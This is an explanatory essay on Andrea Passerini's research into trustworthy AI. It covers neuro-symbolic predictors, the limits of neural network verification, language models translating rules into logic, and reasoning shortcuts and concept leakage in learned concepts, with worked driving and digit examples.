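# Andrea Passerini on symbolic knowledge and human feedback for trustworthy AI

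## What Passerini means by trustworthy AI

Andrea Passerini is a full professor in the Department of Information Engineering and Computer Science at the University of Trento, in northern Italy. Passerini heads the Structured Machine Learning group there and coordinates TANGO, an EU-funded project on decisions that people and machines make together. The group describes its approach as combining statistical methods, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules.

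A machine learning model learns from examples. For example, engineers show it many pictures labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The dominant kind of model is the deep neural network, which passes an input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. These networks are often very accurate, but people can't read the reason for any one answer from the millions of adjusted numbers.

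In *Beyond the black box*, an interview for the series Grow Digital Insights, Passerini (2025) treats trustworthiness as both a technical and a social problem. In critical settings, people need verifiable models with as little risk of error as possible. With large language models, which power chatbots, they also need protection from bias and invented facts, and explanations that help them judge an answer. These models can be very convincing when they are wrong, so Passerini repeats the half-joke that you must already know the answer to know whether you can trust it. Experts such as doctors and programmers are better off because they can often check an output faster than they could produce one. Passerini adds that benchmark scores are not enough to establish trustworthiness, because trust also depends on users' ability to tell when to rely on the machine, and automation bias (accepting its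 output unchecked) weakens that ability.

The interview is the main source for Passerini's own argument. Passerini also speaks alone in one sentence quoted in a University of Trento press release, *AI* (2023), and in the abstract of a Padua talk, *It takes two to TANGO* (2025), which the organisers postponed. Both are about mutual understanding between people and machines, and neither mentions verification or logical rules. The findings in the research papers belong to teams, since the University of Trento's list of Passerini's publications shows many papers with several co-authors.

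### A car, a camera and a rule

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, one of those joint papers (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), uses a driving example to introduce most of the vocabulary. A car must stop or go based on an image from its camera. That final answer is the *label*. An ordinary network could map the image straight to the label, with no intermediate stage that a person could inspect.

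The alternative goes through *concepts*, properties that a person can name. Here they are "red light" and "pedestrian". A neural network called the *concept extractor* looks at the image and estimates whether each is present. Then an *inference layer* works out the label from the concepts, using *prior knowledge* that someone has written down in logic:

(pedestrian or red light) if and only if stop.

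This arrangement is a *neuro-symbolic predictor*. Suppose the extractor gives a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the inference layer treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. A passenger who wants to know why the car braked can look at the two concept scores and the rule.

### Accuracy for the wrong reason

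Passerini starts from the claim that learned models offer no absolute guarantee of correctness. This is hard to dispute, because training checks a model against a finite set of examples, and many different models could fit those examples but give different outputs on other inputs. Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Passerini, make the same point in a paper on classifiers for vehicles, industrial plants and medical devices. In the abstract, listed by the University of Trento, they describe classifiers as inherently prone to error, especially on inputs unlike those encountered before.

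A model can also be highly accurate while relying on the wrong cue, which Passerini calls being "right for the wrong reason". His example is a system that seems to recognise wolves. In its training pictures, the wolves always stood in snow and the dogs did not, so the model learned to detect snow and may classify a dog in a snowy landscape as a wolf.

The story comes from an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input drove a single prediction. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 hand-picked images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate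 students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each image mattered, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and some of the shift may come from asking the same people twice.

The staged failure shows that this can happen and that trained people can miss it, but the same paper has better evidence that it happens without staging. Researchers had long tested text classifiers on a standard collection of online posts that includes one group on atheism and one on Christianity. A classifier trained on these posts reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. It had relied on message headers and authors' names. A second version, trained after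 the researchers had removed many of these giveaways, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages.

Pictures like those the students saw are close to what Passerini calls saliency or heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to its classification. Passerini thinks a fully transparent explanation of a network with thousands of layers is unrealistic, and offers these maps as the feasible substitute. A map can show that the snow contributed to the classification, but the viewer has to know that snow is a bad reason to call something a wolf.

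### Is more data enough?

The obvious reply to the wolf story is that 20 pictures are far too few. Passerini considers a more general version of this reply, that a model trained on enough data will rarely meet an out-of-distribution case, one too different from its training data. The interview links this argument especially with large language models.

There are good arguments for relying on scale. Millions of photographs would include wolves on grass and huskies in snow, so snow would stop being a useful cue. Broad training also means that fewer inputs differ sharply from the training data. People don't usually ask for absolute guarantees either. Nobody can prove that a human driver will brake, but society accepts drivers because most of them brake most of the time. A system with explicit rules also still has to recognise the pedestrian, which is a perception problem that more data helps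 to solve. If nearly all the remaining errors are perception errors, a defender of scale can fairly ask what the rules add.

Passerini briefly answers that more data can improve accuracy but can't guarantee that a model will behave correctly in every context. This is logically right but doesn't quite meet the objection, because the thesis is that errors will be rare, not that they will never happen. The real disagreement is over whether errors can become rare enough for the job, and whether anyone could know that they had.

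More data removes a false cue only if the cue fails to predict the label in the new examples, which weakens the case for scale on both counts. Thousands more posts from the same discussion groups would have carried the same kinds of headers, and the classifier would have kept relying on them. Someone has to suspect the cue, or collect data from enough different sources that some examples happen to contradict it.

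If a car gets through *n* independent test scenes without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under one in a million therefore takes about three million scenes without an error. This bound holds only for scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes, so it wouldn't apply in a city with unfamiliar traffic signals.

So the premise about data holds in the modest form Passerini gave it, but how much it matters depends on the stakes. Rare errors are fine in film recommendations, where scale may well be enough. It is reasonable to demand something firmer for a car, although explicit rules are not the only way to provide it. For example, Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues propose that a classifier in a critical system should reject its uncertain predictions and hand over to a safety measure elsewhere in the system.

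### How far verification has come

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than testing because it tries to prove that a network's output stays within a given range for every input in a region, while a test checks one input at a time. Passerini said in July 2025 that verification took so much computation that it was feasible only for networks with few nodes, and that safety-critical fields such as aviation often use smaller models because they can be verified.

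A toy network shows why verification can take so much computation. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit alone can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives 2, and the proof fails. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. When *x* is positive the second unit is zero, and when *x* is negative the first is, so the output is at most 1 in either case. One split is enough here, but every unit that might be on or off can require another, and *n* such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Modern tools avoid most of the splitting by computing much tighter limits, but the worst case is still exponential.

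In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the yearly contest for these tools, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. The contest's benchmarks also support the remark about aviation. One classic benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 networks that give aircraft turn advice to prevent collisions, and each has only 300 neurons.

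However, size alone is less of a barrier than it was. The contest also includes VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in a benchmark that dates from 2022, three years before the interview. Taken literally, "few nodes" already understated what researchers were attempting. For a network this large, though, they try to prove only that changing the pixels of a particular photograph, sometimes just one pixel, will not alter the classification.

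More recent designs appear in the contest only in reduced form. Ladner and colleagues describe two vision transformers (image models built on the architecture behind today's language models) with two and three layers. Their accuracy is about 60% on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and the property to prove allows each pixel value to change by 1/255, a single step of brightness. The object detector in the contest has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. In a benchmark on camera movement, the shifts are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. For text, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that reads the list, so the proof does not cover the language model.

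A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produces it. The organisers give 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and two of the benchmarks are designed mainly to catch verifier errors. Rounding in computer arithmetic can still change the result in borderline cases.

Passerini's premise still holds in late 2026, with a correction about size. Nobody in this contest is verifying a full-scale language model or a complete driving system. Faster tools also won't remove the need to describe precisely which inputs a verifier should cover. "Every image within one brightness step of this one" is precise, but "every image with a pedestrian in it" has no formula in terms of pixels. Marconato and colleagues point to methods that state such a property using the network's own learned concept of "pedestrian", and warn that the result means little if the network has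 learned the concept wrongly.

### What the rules add

In the last part of the interview, Passerini proposes using a predictive system to recognise road signs and pedestrians, then applying logical rules from the highway code to decide what the car does. He claims that such symbolic components allow "more formal and interpretable control".

This is true for the part of the system that the rules cover. The stop rule uses two yes-or-no concepts, so anyone can check by hand that it gives the right label for all four combinations. A lawyer or a traffic engineer can read the rule and object to it. No one can check the weights of a network that goes straight from pixels to "stop" in this way.

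The concept extractor is still a learned model, so everything Passerini says about learned models applies to it. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road at dusk and the extractor gives a probability of 0.05 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "red light". The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, just under 0.1, so the car drives on even though it has applied its rule correctly. Passerini claims only "more control" than a bare network offers, which is not a guarantee about the car as a whole. The extractor can also attach the wrong meaning to a concept while the labels still come out right, which is harder to notice. Marconato and colleagues call this error a reasoning shortcut.

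## Symbolic knowledge: what rules guarantee and where they come from

Passerini's work with explicit rules goes back more than a decade, to methods that used neither images nor deep networks. In those methods, every term in a rule had a fixed meaning before learning began, which is no longer true when a network has to identify what the terms refer to in an image.

### Designing objects under constraints

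Teso, Sebastiani and Passerini wanted a program that could learn from a few examples how to design new objects, such as a layout of blocks or a recipe (*Structured Learning Modulo Theories*, 2014). These designs mix yes-or-no facts (two blocks touch) with numbers (a block is 0.3 wide), and most logic-based learning methods of the time handled numbers badly. They therefore built on a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories*, a type of program from formal verification that reasons about logic and arithmetic together.

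The user writes two sorts of constraint. Hard constraints must hold. Each soft constraint *k* has a weight *wₖ*, which the program learns, and a candidate output *O* for an input *I* gets the score

score(I, O) = w₁ψ₁(I, O) + … + wₘψₘ(I, O),

where ψₖ measures how well the output meets soft constraint *k*. To make a prediction, the solver finds the output with the highest score among those that satisfy every hard constraint. Training uses the solver too. For each example it searches for a wrong output that scores too close to the right one, the learner changes the weights so that the right one wins by a margin, and the two steps repeat until the solver finds no more serious rivals.

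In one experiment the program had to build stairways out of rectangular blocks inside a square. The hard constraints only required the blocks to stay inside the square, run in order from left to right and not overlap. The program had to learn the rest of what makes a stairway by weighting features such as step height, step width and the amount of material. With two training examples it sometimes drew flawed stairways, especially with ten blocks. With four examples, none longer than five blocks, its ten-block stairways were perfect.

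The researchers defined "left" for the program, so it didn't have to learn the meaning. Block *i* touches block *j* from the left if the right edge of *i* has the same horizontal position as the left edge of *j*, and the top or bottom of *i* lies within the vertical range of *j*. A fixed definition can still be wrong, and this one, as printed, misses cases where *i* touches *j* but extends both above and below it. Because the definition is explicit, a reader can find this mistake by checking it on paper.

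### Learning the constraints themselves

*Learning Constraints from Examples* (De Raedt, Passerini and Teso, 2018) surveys methods that learn constraints instead of relying on people to write them. The learner starts with variables, candidate constraints, and examples labelled as allowed or forbidden by an unknown set of rules. It has to choose constraints so that every allowed example satisfies all of them and each forbidden example violates at least one of them.

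The simplest method in the survey is one the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The program lists every short clause (an "or" of variables and negated variables) and deletes each one that an allowed example breaks. It needs no forbidden examples.

For example, take three yes-or-no variables: "green" (the light is green), "clear" (the road is clear) and "forward" (the car moves forward). They allow 26 different clauses. Suppose a driver's log shows the car moving when the light is green and the road is clear, and standing still in the other three combinations of light and road. The surviving clauses then amount to "forward if and only if green and clear", the rule an engineer would want. But if the log contains no case of a blocked road at a green light, the clause "if green, then clear" also survives, and the learned rules treat that case as impossible. Errors in the data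 can instead remove correct rules. If a driver fails to move even once when the light is green and the road is clear, that example permanently deletes "if green and clear, then forward", because Valiant's method assumes that the examples contain no mistakes.

Later methods go well beyond this. ModelSeeker, a program in the survey, recovered the constraints behind the schedule of the Bundesliga, the German football league, from a single example schedule. Other methods learn weights for soft constraints. In *Learning SMT(LRA) Constraints using SMT Solvers*, Kolb, Teso and colleagues, including Passerini, learn formulas that combine logic with numerical inequalities.

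All of them start from data whose columns already have defined meanings. De Raedt and colleagues note that many constraint-programming methods assume the variables and the basic relations between them, such as "equal" or "at least", are given. In the driving example, the log already contains "green: yes", so the learner doesn't have to detect the color of the traffic light.

### A layer and a penalty

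A neural network is still needed to recognize the traffic light, and researchers have found two main ways to make it respect a rule as it does so. Passerini did not originate either, although his frequent co-author Stefano Teso helped design one.

Suppose a network looks at an image *x* and assigns a probability q(y|x) to each combination *y* of values for the variables in a rule K. Let c(y) be 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The total probability of the allowed combinations is then

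Z = Σ q(y|x) c(y).

The *semantic probabilistic layer*, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaces the network's last layer with one that computes

p(y|x; K) = q(y|x) c(y) / Z.

Forbidden combinations get a probability of exactly zero, and dividing by Z rescales the rest to add up to one. This follows from the arithmetic, so it holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training.

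The older idea, the *semantic loss*, comes from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It leaves the network's structure unchanged and adds a penalty of −log Z during training, multiplied by a weight the engineer chooses. The penalty is zero when all the probability lies on allowed combinations and grows as more of it moves to forbidden ones. It depends only on what the rule permits, so two ways of writing the same rule give the same penalty.

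Adding up Z directly soon becomes impractical, since 24 yes-or-no variables already have more than 16 million combinations. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this by compiling the rule into a *circuit*, a graph of sums and products that computes Z in time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, even the smallest circuit is enormous, which limits the method in practice.

### One rule, worked through

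Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, a paper that Passerini co-authored, illustrate the layer with the rule

(green and clear) ⇒ forward,

where the arrow means "if … then". It forbids one combination out of eight, the one in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move forward.

Say the network gives "green" a probability of 0.9, "clear" 0.8 and "forward" 0.3, and treats them as independent. The forbidden combination then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so Z = 0.496. The semantic loss, using the natural logarithm, is −log 0.496, or about 0.70. The layer removes the forbidden combination and divides everything else by 0.496:

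| Variable | Before the rule | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Forward | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Applying the rule changes the most likely combination from the forbidden one to "green, clear, forward", which then has a probability of about 0.44, so the car moves.

The layer meets the rule partly by raising "forward" and partly by lowering the concept scores for the scene. "Clear" drops from 0.80 to 0.60 without any new evidence about the road from the camera. This is correct as probability theory, because if the car probably shouldn't move, then under this rule the light is probably not green or the road is probably not clear. But if "forward" was low only because the network is bad at predicting it, a passenger who reads the concept scores as a report of what the camera saw would be misled.

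During training, the semantic loss likewise raises "forward" and lowers "green" and "clear". A network that never reports a green light would also minimize this loss, so the training labels have to prevent that.

### Guarantee or encouragement

The practical difference appears after training, when the penalty no longer applies and the network can break the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues measured this on 18 tasks. In one, the model ranks four kinds of sushi, and each kind must get exactly one rank. Without any rule, 6% of the predictions were valid rankings, and the semantic loss raised this to 88%. It helped less on four-by-four sudoku grids of handwritten digits, where the share of valid grids rose from 11% to 23%, and on a puzzle about coloured shapes, where the share of valid predictions rose from 19% to 21%. With the layer and a correct formula, every prediction on every task obeyed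 the rules.

A system can obey the rules and still be inaccurate. On a multiplication task with handwritten digits, the layer reached an F1 score of 0.98, against 0.71 for a network with no rules. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But on a task with 100 classes of photographs, the layer scored 0.35 and the network without rules 0.52. The only rule in that task is that each picture belongs to one class, which a system can satisfy while naming the wrong class. The two networks shared the part that processes the image but differed in their final layers, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

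Even the semantic loss can improve accuracy when labels are scarce, because a rule also applies to unlabelled pictures. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples and used the loss to enforce "exactly one digit" on the unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. The rule probably accounts for only part of the gain, since training with a standard penalty for indecisive predictions, without any rule, reached 96.3%.

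### Who writes the rules?

An obvious objection is that someone must write the rules in formal logic, which takes an expert and is easy to get wrong. For example, Bortolotti and colleagues paraphrase the green-light rule as saying that the car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. Read strictly, the formula requires the car to move in that case and does not forbid moving on a red light. A safety engineer would more likely want the arrow reversed, forward ⇒ (green and clear). With the same starting probabilities, that version lowers the probability of "forward" from 0.30 to 0.24 instead of doubling it.

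The paper, dated October 2026, mainly tests whether large language models can do this translation. The researchers built a benchmark, auto-nesy-bench, from the same 18 tasks, which include driving scenes, chest X-rays and restaurant reviews. A model receives the rules in English and must produce a logical formula, either directly or as a short Python program that generates it. If the output has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and can try again. The researchers then count the combinations of values that both the generated formula and the correct one allow and those that only one allows, and compute an F1 score from these counts.

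They tested eleven models that anyone can download. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.786 across output formats when it had detailed descriptions, and 0.954 when it wrote its answer with the Python library CPMpy. The worst averaged 0.040, partly because more than half of its answers had syntax errors. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.963 on an existing set of short logic puzzles, but only 0.324 on much larger scheduling and combinatorial problems. That model dates from 2025, so these scores probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

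The researchers also trained semantic probabilistic layers with the generated formulas. Using CPMpy and detailed descriptions, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were logically equivalent to the correct one. Prediction F1 averaged less than 0.03 below that of layers with the experts' formulas. Of two smaller models, one failed to yield a working layer on six tasks and the other on seven.

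### Too strict, too loose, or simply wrong

A formula that is too strict rules out correct combinations. The layer gives them zero probability, and training cannot raise it. When Bortolotti and colleagues switched to shorter, less explicit descriptions, gpt-oss-120b's formula for one version of the coloured-shapes puzzle allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and prediction F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.45.

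Formulas that were too loose did little harm. On a task with ten classes of photographs, two models wrote formulas that allowed about 19 times as many combinations as they should have, and F1 fell by 0.06 to 0.07. The same models' exactly correct formulas also lowered F1 by 0.06 on that task, so almost none of the drop came from the looseness. The network could learn from the training data that the extra combinations never occur.

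The researchers acknowledge that this reassurance only covers test data that resemble the training data. Many safety rules exist for situations that are rare or absent in training. If a formula omits "never enter a junction against a red light" and the training drivers never ran a red light, the omission won't show up in the test scores. The layer then won't stop the car from running one, so in a car the loose error may be the more dangerous one.

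Some formulas were wrong in both directions. One driving task, ROAD-R, comes with 243 hand-written logical clauses about what can appear together in a road scene. Qwen3-8b, the smallest of the three models tested in this part of the study, worked from the shorter description and produced a formula so inaccurate that none of the resulting predictions met the real requirements. The layer had enforced that formula every time. It guarantees only that predictions satisfy the formula it is given, and nothing in the mathematics shows whether that formula is right.

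The accuracy of the formulas therefore depends heavily on the quality of the description. With the shorter texts, only nine of gpt-oss-120b's 16 usable formulas were equivalent to the correct ones. Two of the researchers wrote both versions, first as an expert and then as a non-expert, so real users' descriptions might be vaguer still. The detailed version for chest X-rays lists which severity code goes with each number of findings. A language model can turn this list into logic so that the expert doesn't have to learn a notation, but a doctor still had to decide on the list. The doctor or an engineer can also read the resulting formula and correct it.

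Every prompt also gave the language models the complete list of variables, each with its name and meaning, because the researchers wanted to test translation separately from *symbol grounding*, the problem of connecting a symbol to the thing it stands for. Marconato and colleagues observe that people tend to take this connection for granted because a symbol in an ordinary logic program means whatever its author intended, but that a network trained under the same rules can learn a reasoning shortcut.

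## Why obeying the rules does not fix what concepts mean

The training data for a neuro-symbolic predictor usually includes the correct label for every picture but no concept annotations. The training algorithm therefore evaluates the concept extractor only by the labels that follow from its concepts. Under the stop rule, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light still stops, as it should, so training has no error to correct.

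Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, a paper that Passerini co-authored, define this failure exactly. Let D be a training set of inputs *x* with labels *y*, and let K be the rules. Training looks for the extractor with the highest average log-likelihood,

L = (1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x; K),

which rises as the predictor gives more probability to the right labels. A reasoning shortcut is an extractor that reaches the highest possible L although its concepts differ from the true ones. The word "highest" matters. A network that misreads pedestrians because it has trained too briefly also gets labels wrong, and more training can fix that. With a shortcut, the labels are already as good as they can be.

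### Counting the shortcuts

The stop rule is small enough to count by hand. It has two concepts, so there are four possible scenes: an empty road, a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together. Suppose the training data include all four, and the extractor always gives the same definite answer for the same scene. It then works like a lookup table α, which turns each true scene *g* into a reported scene α(g). Marconato and colleagues count the tables for which

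rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every scene g in the training data.

Only the empty road means "go", so the extractor has to report it correctly. It can report each of the other scenes as any of the three that mean "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 tables that label every training picture correctly. One is the intended table and 26 are shortcuts. Adding more pictures of the same four scenes would not reduce this number.

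The mistake matters when someone reuses the concepts. The same paper describes an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. Suppose it may go exactly when no pedestrian is present. If it reuses an extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights, it will drive on with someone in the road. Of the 27 tables, 15 would cause this in at least one scene. Another eight would only make the ambulance wait unnecessarily at a red light, and four would always give the right decision.

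In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues concede that shortcuts are harmless when people need only accurate labels that obey the rules on familiar tasks. The explanations would still be false, though. For example, if a car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation given to a passenger would be that the light was red.

### Four causes

The rules, the scenes in the training data, the training objective and the extractor's architecture determine the count. The table shows what happens to the stop task when one or more of them change.

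| Version of the stop task | Solutions that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| All four scenes in the data | 27 | 26 |
| No scene with both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 | 35 |
| Ambulance task learned as well | 4 | 3 |
| Different scenes must get different concepts | 6 | 5 |
| Ambulance task and different concepts | 2 | 1 |
| Each concept depends only on its own true factor | 1 | 0 |

If the data never show a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor can report that scene as anything, which gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

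Learning the ambulance task at the same time separates a red light alone, where only the car must stop, from the two scenes with a pedestrian, where both vehicles must stop. The extractor can still label each pedestrian scene as either a pedestrian alone or a pedestrian at a red light, so 2 × 2 = 4 solutions remain. All four identify the pedestrian correctly, but three would fail in a later task that depends on the light.

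To give different scenes different concepts, engineers can change the objective so that a second network has to redraw the picture from the concepts and some extra variables for style. It can't redraw two different scenes from identical concepts, so each "stop" scene needs its own combination. That leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 solutions, five of which are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights throughout, and the second network can learn to redraw the pictures from the swapped concepts.

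The last row restricts the architecture. If the "red light" answer can depend only on whether there is a red light, and likewise for pedestrians, only the intended solution fits the four labels. This is a form of *disentanglement*. The restriction is the most effective change in the table and in principle needs no concept annotations, but in a street scene something first has to find the light and the pedestrian. The 2026 overview mentions using object detectors and warns that they add errors. Many detectors are also trained on pictures in which people marked the objects, so the human annotation may only have moved to an earlier stage.

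### What the count assumes

The counts are exact only under strong assumptions. The picture must determine the true concepts, which it doesn't when, for example, a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. The concepts must determine a single label. The rules must be correct and use the right set of concepts. Training must reach the best possible score, as if it had unlimited data, and the extractor must be able to learn every table that the count includes.

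Training may favour some solutions over others, so having 26 shortcuts among 27 solutions doesn't mean that a network has a 96% chance of learning a shortcut.

An extractor can also divide its probability between several tables, so two solutions are enough to create infinitely many mixtures. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that, under the assumptions above, it is often enough to count the definite tables. If none of them is a shortcut, no mixture is one either, and every optimal model has learned the intended concepts. The proof requires an inference layer that gives no advantage to splitting probability between concepts that lead to different labels. According to the 2026 overview, the semantic probabilistic layer meets this condition.

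### Do networks really learn shortcuts?

Predictors can obey the rules and still learn the wrong concepts, even when the data are complete. Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor. DeepProbLog derives the label from the concepts with probabilistic logic, logic tensor networks turn the rules into degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the third kind uses the semantic loss.

In one task, the network received three bits and had to produce three concepts whose parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) gave the label. The bits were already the true concepts, so the network only had to copy them. The researchers trained models from different random starts until they had 30 near-optimal ones of each kind, and all of them had learned a shortcut. This is less surprising given that the rule allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions.

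Another task was to add two handwritten digits, with all 100 possible pairs in the training data. Shortcuts appeared in about 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of those with the semantic loss and all of the logic tensor networks. When the researchers disentangled the extractor, the share fell to zero in both tasks. For sums, this meant reading each digit separately with the same network. Two 3s add up to 6, so a network that must read both in the same way can only read them as 3.

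This remedy failed when the data were incomplete. One version included only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The networks processed each digit separately and reached label F1 scores between 85% and 99%, but their concept scores were below 1%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. They had learned a consistent but wrong code in which even and odd digits could be swapped, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12.

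Other remedies that need no annotations did little here. Redrawing the input left the concept scores near zero. Encouraging the network to use all the concept values about equally often raised the logic tensor networks' concept score to 54% but lowered their label score from 98% to 82%. With the same remedy, DeepProbLog's label score rose from 85% to 98%, but its concept score and that of the models with the semantic loss stayed near zero.

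The same researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions. DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 71% on the actions but only 39% on the concepts. An extractor trained directly on annotated concepts reached 60%, so the difficulty of the images doesn't explain the whole gap. For some actions, DeepProbLog gave every scene the same combination of concepts. Some annotations in this dataset are poor, especially those for left turns, which makes all the concept scores less reliable.

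In 2024 a team led by Bortolotti released rsbench, a library of tasks and tools for studying shortcuts. Before anyone trains a model, its countrss tool estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. Marconato and colleagues explain that countrss writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and uses a solver to approximate the number of solutions. It has to assume disentanglement, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. The library also measures *concept collapse*, which is how much an extractor merges different concepts. This measure catches a model that reports every hazard as a red light, but misses one that swaps two concepts without merging them.

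Large pretrained models might avoid some shortcuts, since matching huge numbers of pictures to captions probably requires them to tell a person from a traffic light. The 2026 overview describes this as plausible but cites studies from 2025 in which such models misidentified basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better, but pretraining does not guarantee that a particular concept has the intended meaning.

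### Would more rules cure the problem?

In principle, a fuller set of rules than the stop rule could fix what the concepts mean. If every combination of concepts led to its own label, there would be no shortcuts. But 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2,097,152 combinations, and four yes-or-no actions give at most 16 labels. With an unrestricted extractor, the rules would have to exclude all but 16 combinations.

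Adding a sensible rule can still leave many shortcuts. One rule suggested in the 2026 overview is that a light is never red and green at once. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights would break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears at a green light, but it can avoid the conflict by not reporting the green light. With green added as a third concept, six scenes are possible, and the stop rule alone allows 5,184 solutions. The extra rule reduces this to 1,024, of which 1,023 are shortcuts.

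The choice of additional task matters as well. In the overview's toy example, a network reads digits one at a time and sees only two training pairs, 4 with 5 (sum 9) and 3 with 2 (sum 5). There are 60 ways to read the four digits that give the right sums. If the network must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 remain. Adding the product instead leaves four, because the network can still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, without changing the sum or the product. The overview recommends the product and mistakenly states that it leaves only the intended reading. Using the sum, product and comparison together does leave only that reading.

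Combining tasks can work very well. In another of the 2023 experiments, networks received three pairs of digits. Those that learned only the sums had concept scores of practically zero, while those that learned both sums and products scored at least 98%.

More rules can fix the problem if they separate the concepts that the model might confuse. However, each extra task needs its own labels, and some rules cannot be made stricter. For example, tightening the rule for adding two digits would change what addition means.

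For small tasks, people can at least check in advance whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues describe a procedure for this from 2026 work by Takemura and others. Takemura's team also found that the rules are too weak if swapping two concept values turns one valid reading into another, but the absence of such a swap doesn't prove that they are strong enough.

### When the model also learns the rules

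Many concept-based models learn the inference layer from data instead of receiving it from an expert. Bortolotti and colleagues show in the 2025 study that this creates far more room for error. In what they call a *joint reasoning shortcut*, the model predicts the training labels correctly even though its concepts, its rules or both are wrong.

In their example, a model is given two digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can turn each even digit into 0 and each odd digit into 1, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which isn't a valid label.

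If the correct rule were fixed in advance, the model could still take a shortcut by reducing the digits to 0 and 1, but it would label the new pairs correctly. For a version of this task with only small digits, the researchers report 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. In their experiments, popular remedies for ordinary shortcuts often failed to recover the intended concepts and rules, even in combination.

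### Concept leakage

A learned concept can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called *concept leakage*. Unlike a shortcut, which attaches the wrong meaning to a concept, leakage can occur even when the concept agrees with every annotation. Suppose a "red light" score is 0.91 by day and 0.97 at night whenever the light is red. Both scores correctly indicate a red light, but the rest of the model can use the difference to distinguish day from night.

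In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) repeated a test for leakage that other researchers had devised. They trained concept extractors on handwritten 4s and 5s, all annotated, to produce one score for "4" and one for "5". They then ran the extractors on the other eight digits and tested whether a simple classifier could tell odd from even using only the two scores. If the scores contained no information beyond "4" and "5", the classifier would do no better than chance.

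The researchers measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so guessing gives 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. A standard concept bottleneck model, which learns its concepts from annotations, leaked about 28%, or 64% accuracy. Their model, GlanceNet, leaked about 2%. It reconstructs each image from its internal variables and rejects inputs that it reconstructs badly or that are far from typical training examples.

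The improvement comes from rejecting unfamiliar inputs, which is useful in a safety system but doesn't make the concepts purer. GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images, and the researchers gave each rejected image a random label. Without rejection, leakage was about 30%, no better than the standard model. In a second test, the extractors learned shape, size and rotation from simple shapes near the centre of the picture, and the classifier then had to work out the position of shapes elsewhere. Leakage was 80% for the standard model, 98% for GlanceNet without rejection and negligible for GlanceNet with rejection.

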